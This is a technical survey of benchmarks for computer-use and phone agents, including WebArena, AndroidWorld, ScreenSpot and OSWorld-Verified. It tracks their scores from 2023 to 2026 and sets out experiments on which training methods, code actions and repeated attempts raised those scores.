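When a task asks for information instead, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Some questions require an exact match, while others only require the answer to contain certain words. When many phrasings would be acceptable, GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

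The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students split 170 sample tasks among themselves and completed 78.24%. About half of the students' failures were careless mistakes, such as giving a distance when asked for a travel time, so a careful agent could beat them without being better at using websites.

GPT-4's score of 14.41% also depended on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues first told GPT-4 to stop if it thought a task was impossible, much as they had told the students. It then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Its score rose to 14.41% when they removed the instruction. The fairest comparison with people is therefore 11.70% against 78.24%, a slightly wider gap than the one usually quoted.

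VisualWebArena followed in January 2024 with 910 tasks that require the agent to look at pictures as well as text. Its checker can also compare images. *VisualWebArena* (2024) reports very high success rates for people and much lower rates for the best agents.

In both benchmarks, the websites keep any changes an agent makes. If an agent buys something by mistake, the correct answer to a later question about the last order could change. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *WebArena-Pro* and reset every website before each task in their own benchmark.

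WebArena-Pro is one of several variants of WebArena whose scores aren't directly comparable with the original's. WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses, keeps the setting but has audited tasks and stricter checking programs. WebArena-Lite keeps only 165 tasks, and *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) found that human review raised the scores of four GPT-5.5 set-ups by 5.45 to 8.49 points.

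WebArena-Pro has 300 new tasks on 20 web applications, and 79 of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video. A task counts as completed only if the agent meets every criterion. The best score in November 2026 was 62.3%, shared by OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. That is below the students' 78.24% on WebArena, but WebArena-Pro's tasks are different and probably harder, so the lower score doesn't show that agents are still behind people on the original test.

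### Simulated phones

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) contains 116 tasks in 20 ordinary Android apps. Before each task, the test software resets the emulated phone, including its clock, which always starts on 15 October 2023. It then fills in details such as names, dates and phone numbers at random.

The test software has full access to the phone's files and databases, so it can usually score a run without reading the screen. If the task was to send a text message, the software searches the messaging database for the specified message and number. If the task was to delete an expense, it checks that the entry is gone. A few tasks have two parts and give half credit for completing only one.

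The best agent in the 2024 paper was M3A, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo and read the accessibility tree. It completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80.0%. The same agent scored 59.7% on the phone version of MiniWoB++, almost twice as high, which suggests that scores on those practice pages overstated its ability.

The random details affect the score. M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% when Rawles and colleagues ran it with three different sets of details, so differences of a few points between two agents may be luck. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld changes the names and dates in the instructions but doesn't systematically change the look of the apps or the data already in them.

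By July 2026 agents had passed the human baseline. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reported 82.6% for its own agent and 80.2% for Gemini 3.1. In November *Coati* (2026) reported that another agent averaged 86.5% over three runs and completed 95 of the 116 tasks in all three.

Some published scores are higher still but hard to reproduce. The makers of the FinalRun agent reported 97.4%, but it completed 71.55% of the tasks when other researchers ran it for *AndroidFlux* (2026) and 59.9% in *Coati*'s comparison. The makers' figure may still be right, because an agent's score depends on which model runs inside it and how the testers set up the phone. In *AndroidFlux*, one Qwen model with a published score of 54.3% scored 48.28% on an ordinary emulator and 23.28% on an emulator packaged in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. FinalRun's 71.55% came from the Docker version, so it may be too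 low.

The best outside evidence that agents have caught up with people comes from the same Docker tests, where MobileRun, an agent running on a Gemini Flash model, completed 95 of 116 tasks (81.90%). That is only two more tasks than the human rate implies, so it is safer to say that MobileRun matched people than that it beat them.

A model can also score well on an emulator but poorly on a real phone. In the tests for *HyMobileAgent*, UI-Venus 1.5, a model of similar size, completed 77.6% of AndroidWorld but only 9.7% of a set of Chinese-language tasks on physical phones. HyMobileAgent fell from 82.6% to 42.0%, even though its makers had designed the second test. The phone tasks may simply be harder, but there is no human baseline to help judge their difficulty.

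### How long the benchmarks lasted

The table compares the histories. The months are upper limits because they are counted to the date of the paper that reports a score, and another agent may have reached that score earlier.

| Benchmark | Launch | First best score | Human baseline | Latest score | Months to human baseline or saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 2018 | Varies with the exercises chosen | 100% (phone version) | 86.1% on 45 exercises, listed in 2024 | No common series |
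| Mind2Web | June 2023 | Varies with the test set | None | Later scores are for the live version | No human baseline to reach |
| WebArena | July 2023 | 14.41% | 78.24% | 62.3% on WebArena-Pro | Unknown for the original tasks |
| ScreenSpot | January 2024 | 53.4% | None | 92.06%; 95.60% on v2 | Saturated within 32 |
| VisualWebArena | January 2024 | Far below people | Very high | No comparable 2026 score | Unknown |
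| AndroidWorld | May 2024 | 30.6% | 80.0% | 86.5%, self-reported | Within 26 (self-reported) or 29 (outside test) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | January 2025 | 18.9% | None | 85.33% on the leaderboard; 92.7% self-reported | Not clearly saturated after 22 |

The two benchmarks with a clear endpoint reached it in less than three years. ScreenSpot-Pro is close to its own, and its scores rose faster than ScreenSpot's. The share of missed clicks on ScreenSpot fell from 46.6% to 7.9% in 33 months, a bit less than sixfold. On the ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard, it fell from 81.1% to 14.7% in 22 months, a similar reduction in two thirds of the time. Progress might have sped up, but ScreenSpot scores may have levelled off long before the latest one, and zooming raised ScreenSpot-Pro scores a great deal.

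Researchers often stopped using a benchmark before its scores reached the maximum. ScreenSpot-Pro appeared a year after ScreenSpot, and its first best score was far lower because its targets were smaller. Joining the two series would therefore show a sharp drop in 2025 that didn't happen. By August 2026, Yutori's list of leaderboards included none of the seven benchmarks in the table. The first on the list was OSWorld-Verified, the corrected desktop test, with a best score of 86.0%.

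## Desktop tasks: the OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the best agent on OSWorld completed 12.24% of its desktop tasks. By August 2026 the best single models completed about 86%, compared with 72.36% for students. Developers reported OSWorld scores throughout this period, so the scores are the fullest record of agents' progress in using a whole computer. Both the test and the usual way of running it changed during that time, so scores from different dates need to be compared with care.

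### What the tasks cover

All 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a free operating system. The main programs are Chrome, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, GIMP, VS Code and the LibreOffice office suite. Of the tasks, 268 need only one program, and 101 need several. Xie and colleagues call the second group workflows. They also adapted 43 tasks for Windows, but the headline scores come from the Ubuntu tasks.

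Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive and may fail to start properly, for example when the test computer's internet address changes. Xie and colleagues let testers leave these tasks out, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others all 369. Leaving them out can shift a score by about two points at most.

The median task took the students 111.94 seconds, although some took 15 minutes or more. Their completion rate fell as tasks got longer, from 84.91% for tasks that took under a minute to 81.08% for those that took one to three minutes and 49.57% for longer ones.

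The students completed between 70% and 75% of each group of tasks, but the success rates of the 2024 agents varied much more. GPT-4 finished more than 20% of the tasks in everyday programs, professional programs and the operating system, but under 4% of the office tasks and under 3% of the workflows. Agents did better when they could type a command than when they had to click around a spreadsheet.

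### The starting point in April 2024

GPT-4 set the 12.24% record without seeing the screen at all, since it read the accessibility tree as text. The best agent that worked from screenshots alone, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, scored 5.80%. (One passage of the OSWorld paper gives 5.26% for screenshots, which is the score of GPT-4V.)

An agent that answered FAIL every time would have scored 8.1% because of the 30 impossible tasks. No agent in the paper that worked from screenshots alone reached that score.

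Anthropic and OpenAI later tested their agents on screenshots, so 5.80% is a fairer starting point for them than the usual 12.24%. Starting from 12.24% makes progress in the first months look slower than it was for agents that used screenshots.

### How OSWorld became OSWorld-Verified

By mid-2025, websites used in the benchmark had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and some checkers rejected correct answers. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten people spent about two months on repairs, working through more than 300 pieces of feedback from AI companies and researchers.

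One task asked the agent to set two paragraphs to double line spacing. The original checker did not account for the blank line between them, which a user could reasonably leave alone or double-space too. The team made the checker accept both results. It mostly repaired checkers and changed tasks only when necessary, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable.

The team also moved the virtual machines to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 can run at once, and set up a list of verified results. To be listed, a developer normally gives the maintainers the agent's code to run. Trusted institutions can submit records of their own runs instead, so "verified" doesn't always mean that an outsider ran the test.

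### The scores

The two tables draw on the original papers and announcements and on two later collections. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' list as it stood on 7 August 2026. Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores, also includes results that companies reported themselves. A dash marks a missing detail.

The first table covers single models.

| Date | Model | Score | Version | Step budget | Who ran the test |
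|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree | 12.24% | Original | 15 | OSWorld's makers |
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots | 5.80% | Original | 15 | OSWorld's makers |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original | 15 | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | Original | 50 | Anthropic |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator's model (CUA) | 38.1% | Original | — | OpenAI |
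| 28 July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 31.3% | Verified | 50 | Maintainers' list |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified | 50 | Maintainers' list |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | — | Anthropic |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | — | OpenAI |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |
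| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Verified | — | Alibaba |

The second covers frameworks, which combine several models, several attempts or extra tools. It also includes OSAgent, whose maker has not said which model the agent is built on.

| Date | System | Score | Version | Step budget | Who ran the test |
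|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Verified | 150 | Maintainers' list |
| 23 October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.26% | — | — | TheAGI Company |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |
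| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | 100 | Maintainers' list |

Small differences between scores in these tables mean little. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 18.5%, and a score near 86% would have an interval about as wide. Scores also vary between runs. Holo3's 80.4% is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and most entries on the maintainers' list come from a single run.

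The step budget matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose by about seven points when Anthropic raised the budget from 15 to 50 steps and improved the prompt. Its score on office tasks more than doubled, from 7.7% to 17.9%, but its score on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. That fall is probably noise, because it was a drop from 13 to 10 of only 24 tasks.

The maintainers later ran several models at three budgets. The figures that Yutori reproduces show how differently the models used the extra steps:

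| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing when the limit rose from 50 to 100 steps, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost five points. Part of the rise in headline scores therefore comes from testers allowing longer runs, though the extra steps help only agents that can use them. Even at 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly three times what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored on the original benchmark a year earlier.

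### What frameworks add

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in Anthropic's own test. Frameworks built on it scored between 66.0% and 76.3% on the maintainers' list, with 100 steps and one attempt per task. Most of these frameworks let the agent run code. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which also allows this, scored 90.2%.

Agent S3 scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and selecting one. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. Repeated attempts are easy in a virtual machine but not always possible on a person's own computer, where some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

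The advantage of frameworks over single models has shrunk. In early August 2025, CoACT-1 led the best single model on the maintainers' list by 17 points. A year later, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent led by about four. The gap narrowed partly because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for a large lead as they rise. But the advantage also shrank in terms of the odds of success, which account for that limit. CoACT-1's odds were about twice those of the best single model, while the Intelligence-Indeed Agent's were about one and a half times as high.

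### When agents passed the human baseline

The date of the first score above 72.36% depends on whether the reader accepts a company's own figures. TheAGI Company claimed that OSAgent scored 76.26% in October 2025, which would make it the earliest system in either collection to pass that mark.

Agent S3 was the first system on the maintainers' list to pass the human baseline, in December 2025. Its margin of 0.24 points is less than one task, and it needed ten attempts per task. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score above the baseline for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 in March. On the maintainers' list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell just short in March, with 72.1%. The first single models to pass the baseline there were Kimi K2.6, with 73.1%, and Holo3, both dated 20 April 2026.

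OSWorld scores rose from 12.24% to the human baseline in 18 to 24 months, depending on the standard. It took 24 months by the strictest standard, which requires one model to reach the baseline in one attempt on the maintainers' list.

An agent that passes the human baseline does better than students who were new to the software, but not necessarily better than its regular users. The students failed about one in seven of even the shortest tasks, and Xie and colleagues saw them make many careless errors. An agent might avoid such errors without understanding the software any better than the students do.

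The baseline is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. When Xie and colleagues gave their students 100 tasks from WebArena, the simulated-website benchmark, the students completed 88%. The students in WebArena's own study completed 78.24% of a different sample. This gap of about ten points is larger than the margin by which most of the early systems passed the OSWorld baseline.

XLANG Lab carried the 72% human score over from the original study and did not test people again on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Many of the corrections made the checkers accept more answers, so the same students might score somewhat higher on the new version. Agents at 75% in March 2026 may therefore have been level with the students or slightly behind, but at 86% they are very probably ahead.

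### How fast the scores rose

OSWorld scores rose from 12.24% for GPT-4 to 38.1% for Operator's model, 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. A simple measure of speed is the gain in percentage points divided by the number of months between scores.

Points are a poor unit near the top of the scale, however. An agent that goes from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. Log-odds allow for this. For a success rate $p$, they are

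$$L = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A rate of 50% gives $L = 0$. Going from 45% to 55% raises $L$ by 0.40, and going from 85% to 95% raises it by 1.21.

The table counts OSWorld's launch as the middle of April 2024.

| Interval | Rise in score | Months | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to 23 January 2025 | 12.24% to 38.1% | 9.3 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 23 January to 29 September 2025 | 38.1% to 61.4% | 8.2 | 2.8 | 0.12 |
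| 29 September 2025 to 28 May 2026 | 61.4% to 83.4% | 7.9 | 2.8 | 0.15 |

The average over the whole period is 0.14 in log-odds a month, which means that the odds of success doubled about every five months.

The scores rose by a nearly constant number of percentage points per month. A straight line from the first score to the last predicts 38.3% for January 2025 and 61.2% for September 2025, each within 0.2 points of the actual score. An S-curve whose log-odds rise by a constant amount each month fits less well but still decently, predicting 34.1% and 62.2%.

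A straight line and an S-curve both fit the four scores because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. The slope of an S-curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%. The two shapes differ clearly only near the ends, and two of the four scores lie well within the middle.

The straight line's better fit also depends on which score is used for Operator's model. OpenAI reported 38.1% and found that the model did better with more steps. According to Steel.dev, the same model scored 32.6% with a limit of 50 steps. That score is 1.5 points from the S-curve and 5.7 from the line, so using it makes the S-curve fit better. Four points picked from a noisy record aren't enough to show which shape is right.

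The calculation also mixes two versions of the benchmark, since the first two scores come from the original OSWorld and the last two from OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version. At 50 steps, OpenAI's model scored 32.6% on the original, and computer-use-preview, the version OpenAI sold to developers, scored 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified. The comparison is rough because the two may not be exactly the same model, but the change of benchmark version seems to have made less difference here than the step budget did.

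Comparing two models from one company on the same version of the test gives a cleaner check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about 7.3 months apart, based on the dates in their full names. On the maintainers' list, the gain from the earlier model to the later one averaged 2.2 points a month at 15 steps, 3.1 at 50 steps and 3.7 at 100. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that the monthly gain can vary with the number of steps even when almost everything else stays the same.

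The speeds also depend on the starting score and the test harness. Starting from the best screenshot-only score, 5.80%, raises the speed in the first interval to 3.5 points a month, or 0.25 a month in log-odds. The speed in the last interval may be too high, because Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a revised harness that raised the score of another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, from 79.6% to 85.4%. If Claude Opus 4.8 gained as much, the speed without that gain would have been about 2 points a month.

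Most of these choices give a rate of between 2 and 4 points a month. The rise is far too large for such problems to explain, but the steady rate of 2.8 points a month is partly due to chance.

### Near the ceiling after June 2026

From June, the best scores of single models barely moved. Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4% on Anthropic's revised harness in June, Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% on the maintainers' list in August, and Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max two days later. Alibaba's figure was still the highest in Steel.dev's collection in October.

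The straight line from the earlier scores would have reached 94% by 22 September and 100% in late November. The S-curve, which allows for a ceiling, predicted about 90% for 22 September, closer but still too high. Only the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework, reached 90%.

Newer models also stopped scoring higher than older ones. Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on Anthropic's harness, slightly below Claude Mythos Preview. The maintainers list Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, the same score Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 361 tasks, so the gap between 83.4% and 86.1% is about ten tasks, and run-to-run variation could account for much of it. OSWorld-Verified is saturated, or nearly saturated, for the strongest models.

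The benchmark remained useful for tracking models behind the leading ones. In September, Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, less than four months after Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

A flat score near the top is weak evidence that agents stopped improving. Some of the remaining failures may come from errors in the test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong in an audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. The record may also be flat because neither collection has scores for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out in September.

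Agents can probably still improve on the same kind of work. *OSWorld-Pro* has more than 300 tasks with over 2,800 subgoals in total, and language models judge whether the agent meets each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld's maintainers had already released OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, on 26 June 2026.

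## Experiments on what made the agents better

The best OSWorld scores rose by more than 70 points in a little over two years. Experiments on open models give some idea of why. In one of the clearest, training a model on recordings of a stronger model at work added about 16 points on OSWorld-Verified, and further training by trial and error added almost four more.

In an ablation, researchers add or remove one part of a system, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few ablations of their leading models, so outsiders must infer the causes of those models' gains from open research. Much of that research uses models with around 30 billion parameters, and a method that helps them may help larger models less.

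### Numbered labels on the screen

In 2023 GPT-4V could describe a picture well but was poor at giving coordinates. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used separate image models to outline the objects in a photograph, then printed a number on each, so that GPT-4V could identify an object by its number instead of its coordinates. The software labelled the smallest objects first and placed each number as far as possible from the object's edges, to keep labels off neighbouring objects.

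GPT-4V found 25.7% of the described objects when it had to give coordinates and 86.4% when it could give an object's number instead. In the second case, it had help from another model that had already outlined the objects. The test was small, with 177 objects in 100 everyday photographs.

The labels worked much less well on web pages. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested them in SeeAct. Every test used GPT-4V and changed only how SeeAct matched the model's description of an action to an element on the page. The table shows the percentage of steps SeeAct got right on stored pages from Mind2Web, with 30 tasks in each column.

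| How SeeAct found the element | Websites in the training data | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the text and type the model gave | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered labels on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Multiple choice from a text list | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person identified it | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The text list beat the numbered labels by 18 to 19 points in every column. Zheng and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong label. In 54 of them, the target had no label and the model made one up. In the other 46, it recognised the target but matched it to the wrong label.

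SeeAct completed 37.8% of 90 tasks on live websites with the text list and 51.1% when a person did the matching. Better grounding could therefore have added only about 13 points to its score on these tasks. GPT-4V failed almost half of them even with this help, so later agents also needed to get better at deciding what to do.

### Training on labelled screenshots

An agent that outputs coordinates doesn't need SeeAct's text list, but it has to learn to point accurately. SeeClick taught this with a large set of screenshots in which the position of each element was known, and UGround and OS-Atlas later took the same approach.

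The SeeClick experiment described earlier kept the starting model and task recordings the same and added grounding training, which raised scores on small web exercises by 18.6 points.

Grounding data probably matters less for current models, which already point well. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on recordings of desktop tasks. The model's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 32.68% to 50.56%, even though its accuracy fell from 95.05% to 93.47% on the pointing test ScreenSpot-v2 and from 61.35% to 57.21% on a harder one, OSWorld-G.

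The model clearly got much better at finishing tasks while getting slightly worse at grounding, which is locating the right place on the screen. Part of the improvement came from learning to run code instead of clicking, so the results don't show that grounding has stopped mattering.

### Training on recorded tasks

The next method, supervised fine-tuning, uses recordings of complete tasks to train one model to do the whole job. At each step of a recording, the model receives the request, the current screen and some of what came before, and training adjusts it to produce the recorded action. OpenCUA and ByteDance's UI-TARS are well-known models built this way.

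Good recordings take a lot of work to collect. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recording tool that the company installed on annotators' own computers. ByteDance first tried to add written reasoning to recorded actions afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking. It then had annotators think aloud as they worked. It recruited experts for complex tasks and novices for unfamiliar ones, so that the recordings would include trial and error.

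In a later stage of training, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 proposed actions at each step of a task, and an annotator accepted one or substituted a better one. The resulting recordings include situations that the model's own actions lead to, which may never appear in recordings of a competent person.

Yang and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined 45 desktop applications with real files to create starting points for tasks. One AI agent explored each starting point and wrote a task, and another wrote a program to check the result. Claude then attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept about 31,000 training examples from its successful runs. They added about 40,000 general examples, including some from mathematics and coding, to keep the model from becoming too specialised.

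This training raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on OSWorld-Verified from 46.50% to 62.75%. Both versions could run code, had at most 50 steps and used the same harness. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 11 to 22 percentage points, so the gain is almost certainly real, though its size is uncertain.

The researchers made several further comparisons:

- They removed every example involving the nine application areas that OSWorld covers, which left about 17,000. The score barely changed, at 62.31%, so the model had learned more than how to use the programs on the test.
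- They collected recordings of the same 800 tasks from two teachers. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a score of 58.77%, and those from Kimi K2.5, an open model, gave 54.03%.
- They deleted the written reasoning from the recordings and kept only the actions. With Qwen3-VL-32B, this cut the score from 50.56% to 37.74%. The model had started at 32.68%, so the actions alone produced only about five of the 18 points gained.
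- They added some of the failed runs that they had previously filtered out, which lowered the Qwen3-VL-32B score by 3.5 points.

ByteDance found another use for weaker recordings. It put them into an earlier, broader stage of training and kept the best for fine-tuning.

The OS-Helix result is better evidence of how open models catch up than of how the leading models advance. Qwen learned from recordings of Claude, which already had the skills. Anthropic must have given Claude those skills some other way, and the experiment doesn't show how much the company relied on human recordings, trial and error, or a better general model.

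### Reinforcement learning in live environments

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice that it doesn't get from imitating recordings. The model attempts tasks in a live environment and receives a reward for each attempt. Training makes the choices from its better attempts more likely.

Each attempt changes files or application data, so attempts running at the same time need separate environments. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports that developers usually give each attempt a complete virtual machine or a similar copy of the software. It tests a less resource-intensive method in which environments share some of the underlying system. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines for UI-TARS-2, and Yang and colleagues ran more than a hundred.

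For OS-Helix, a program determined the reward by inspecting the final state of the machine. The model made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to tasks that the model solved about half the time. Before any minimum weight was applied, a task that the model always or never solved had about a seventh of the weight of one it solved half the time.

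The researchers first tried GSPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the agent's score fell from 62.75% to 60.47%, and the share of its actions that ran code rose from 27.9% to 40.0%. They traced the problem to the length of code actions.

GSPO compares the probability that the updated model gives to each token with the probability that the earlier model gave it. If $\delta_t$ is the logarithm of that ratio for token $t$, a training sample with $T$ tokens has the overall ratio

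$$w=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\right)$$

The algorithm uses $w$ to control how strongly the sample changes the model. If a sample contains one 300-token code action and four 25-token clicks, the code action supplies 75% of the average, although it is only one of five actions.

Yang and colleagues first averaged $\delta_t$ within each action, giving $\bar{\delta}_k$ for action $k$, and then averaged over the $K$ actions:

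$$w_{\text{step}}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{\delta}_k\right)$$

The code action now counts for 20%. With the same starting model, tasks and amount of training, the score rose to 66.44%, and the share of code actions stayed close to its original level, at 26.1%. The choice of formula made a difference of about six points, more than the whole gain from reinforcement learning.

UI-TARS-2 shows that the reward doesn't have to come from a program. ByteDance used scripts to score games, but on general web tasks a version of UI-TARS-2 judged each attempt from its text history and last five screenshots. This judge tended to pass failed attempts. ByteDance thinks training worked anyway because a failed attempt can still contain many correct steps that deserve a reward.

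| Benchmark | UI-TARS-2 before reinforcement learning | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% | 4.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6% | 73.3% | 8.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 83.7% | 88.2% | 4.5 |

Most of the GUI practice was in web browsers, so the gains on desktops and phones suggest that some of what the model learned was not specific to browsers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* puts the OSWorld gain at nearly 10.5%, measured relative to the earlier score.

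The table may understate what reinforcement learning contributed. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 in repeated cycles of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning data in each new cycle included successful runs by the previous cycle's model. The "before" scores come from the final cycle, so the model tested had already benefited from reinforcement learning in earlier cycles.

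### One model, stage by stage

OS-Helix-27B gives an unusually complete account of what raised a model's scores. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's scores at each stage on OSWorld-Verified and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Every test allowed up to 50 steps.

| Stage | OSWorld-Verified | Change in points | WindowsAgentArena | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, mouse and keyboard | 46.61% | — | 40.82% | — |
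| Permission to run code | 46.50% | −0.11 | 56.41% | +15.59 |
| Training on recorded tasks | 62.75% | +16.25 | 57.95% | +1.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.44% | +3.69 | 63.87% | +5.92 |

On OSWorld-Verified, the recordings produced most of the improvement. On Windows, they added very little, and letting the model run code helped the most. All the training tasks ran on Ubuntu, and when Yang and colleagues inspected the Windows failures, they found the trained model mixing in Linux-style commands that don't work there. How much each stage contributes therefore depends on the test, even for one model.

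The order of training also matters. Reinforcement learning without the recordings raised the OSWorld-Verified score by only 1.70 points, to 48.20%. A model that rarely succeeds has few good attempts to learn from. The researchers had also chosen the practice tasks to suit the model trained on recordings, so the version trained without them may have been at a disadvantage if it practised on the same tasks.

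Reinforcement learning added 23 points on GIMP and VS Code tasks, but the score on office tasks fell from 72.60% to 69.14%. The confidence interval for the overall gain is about one to eight points.

### Code as an action

An agent can score higher by using the screen better or by bypassing it with code. Before training, letting four Qwen models run code changed their OSWorld-Verified scores by −1.5 to +3.8 points. After training on recordings that mixed code with clicks, OS-Helix-27B scored 62.75% with code and 52.13% without it, a difference of 10.62 points.

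The original Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.61% with mouse and keyboard in one of Yang and colleagues' tables and 42.59% in another. The trained model's score without code was between 5.5 and 9.5 points higher, so training improved its ability to use the screen. The rest of the gain depended on being able to run code during the test.

They also trained two versions on 10,000 examples each, one with only GUI actions and the other with a mix of GUI actions and code. Both could run code during the test. The version trained on the mix scored 60.61% and the GUI-only version scored 57.56%, so learning when to use code added about three points here.

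Comparisons between finished frameworks are harder to interpret because the frameworks differ in many ways besides their use of code. In the scores that Yang and colleagues collected, CoACT-1 and Agent S3, which let the agent run code, scored 59.93% and 62.63% with GPT-5. GTA1, which is limited to the GUI, scored 63.41% with the same model. This isn't a fair test of code, but it shows that adding code doesn't guarantee a better agent.

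Extra tools help much more on some kinds of work than on others. On the English version of BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, the same UI-TARS-2 model scored 7.0% through the GUI alone and 29.6% when it could also use tools such as a command line.

### More attempts and longer runs

Agent S3 scored 6.6 points higher on OSWorld-Verified with ten attempts at each task than with one. A selector model compared the ten attempts and picked one. The ten-attempt version used GPT-5 as well as Claude Opus 4.5, so the extra attempts may not account for the whole gain.

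OS-Helix indicates how much a selector could gain. After reinforcement learning, OS-Helix-27B succeeded in 66.44% of single attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 76.44% of tasks. A perfect selector choosing among the three would therefore gain ten percentage points. A real selector can't see the benchmark's checker, so it will usually gain less.

If each attempt had an independent 66.44% chance of success, the agent would solve about 96% of tasks at least once in three tries ($1-0.3356^3\approx0.96$). The actual figure is 20 points lower because the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time. More attempts help when the agent makes an occasional mistake, but they do little for tasks it doesn't know how to do.

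Reinforcement learning raised the three-attempt score by 5.56 points, from 70.88% to 76.44%, slightly more than it raised the single-attempt score. It therefore seems to have helped the model solve additional tasks and become more consistent on those it could already solve.

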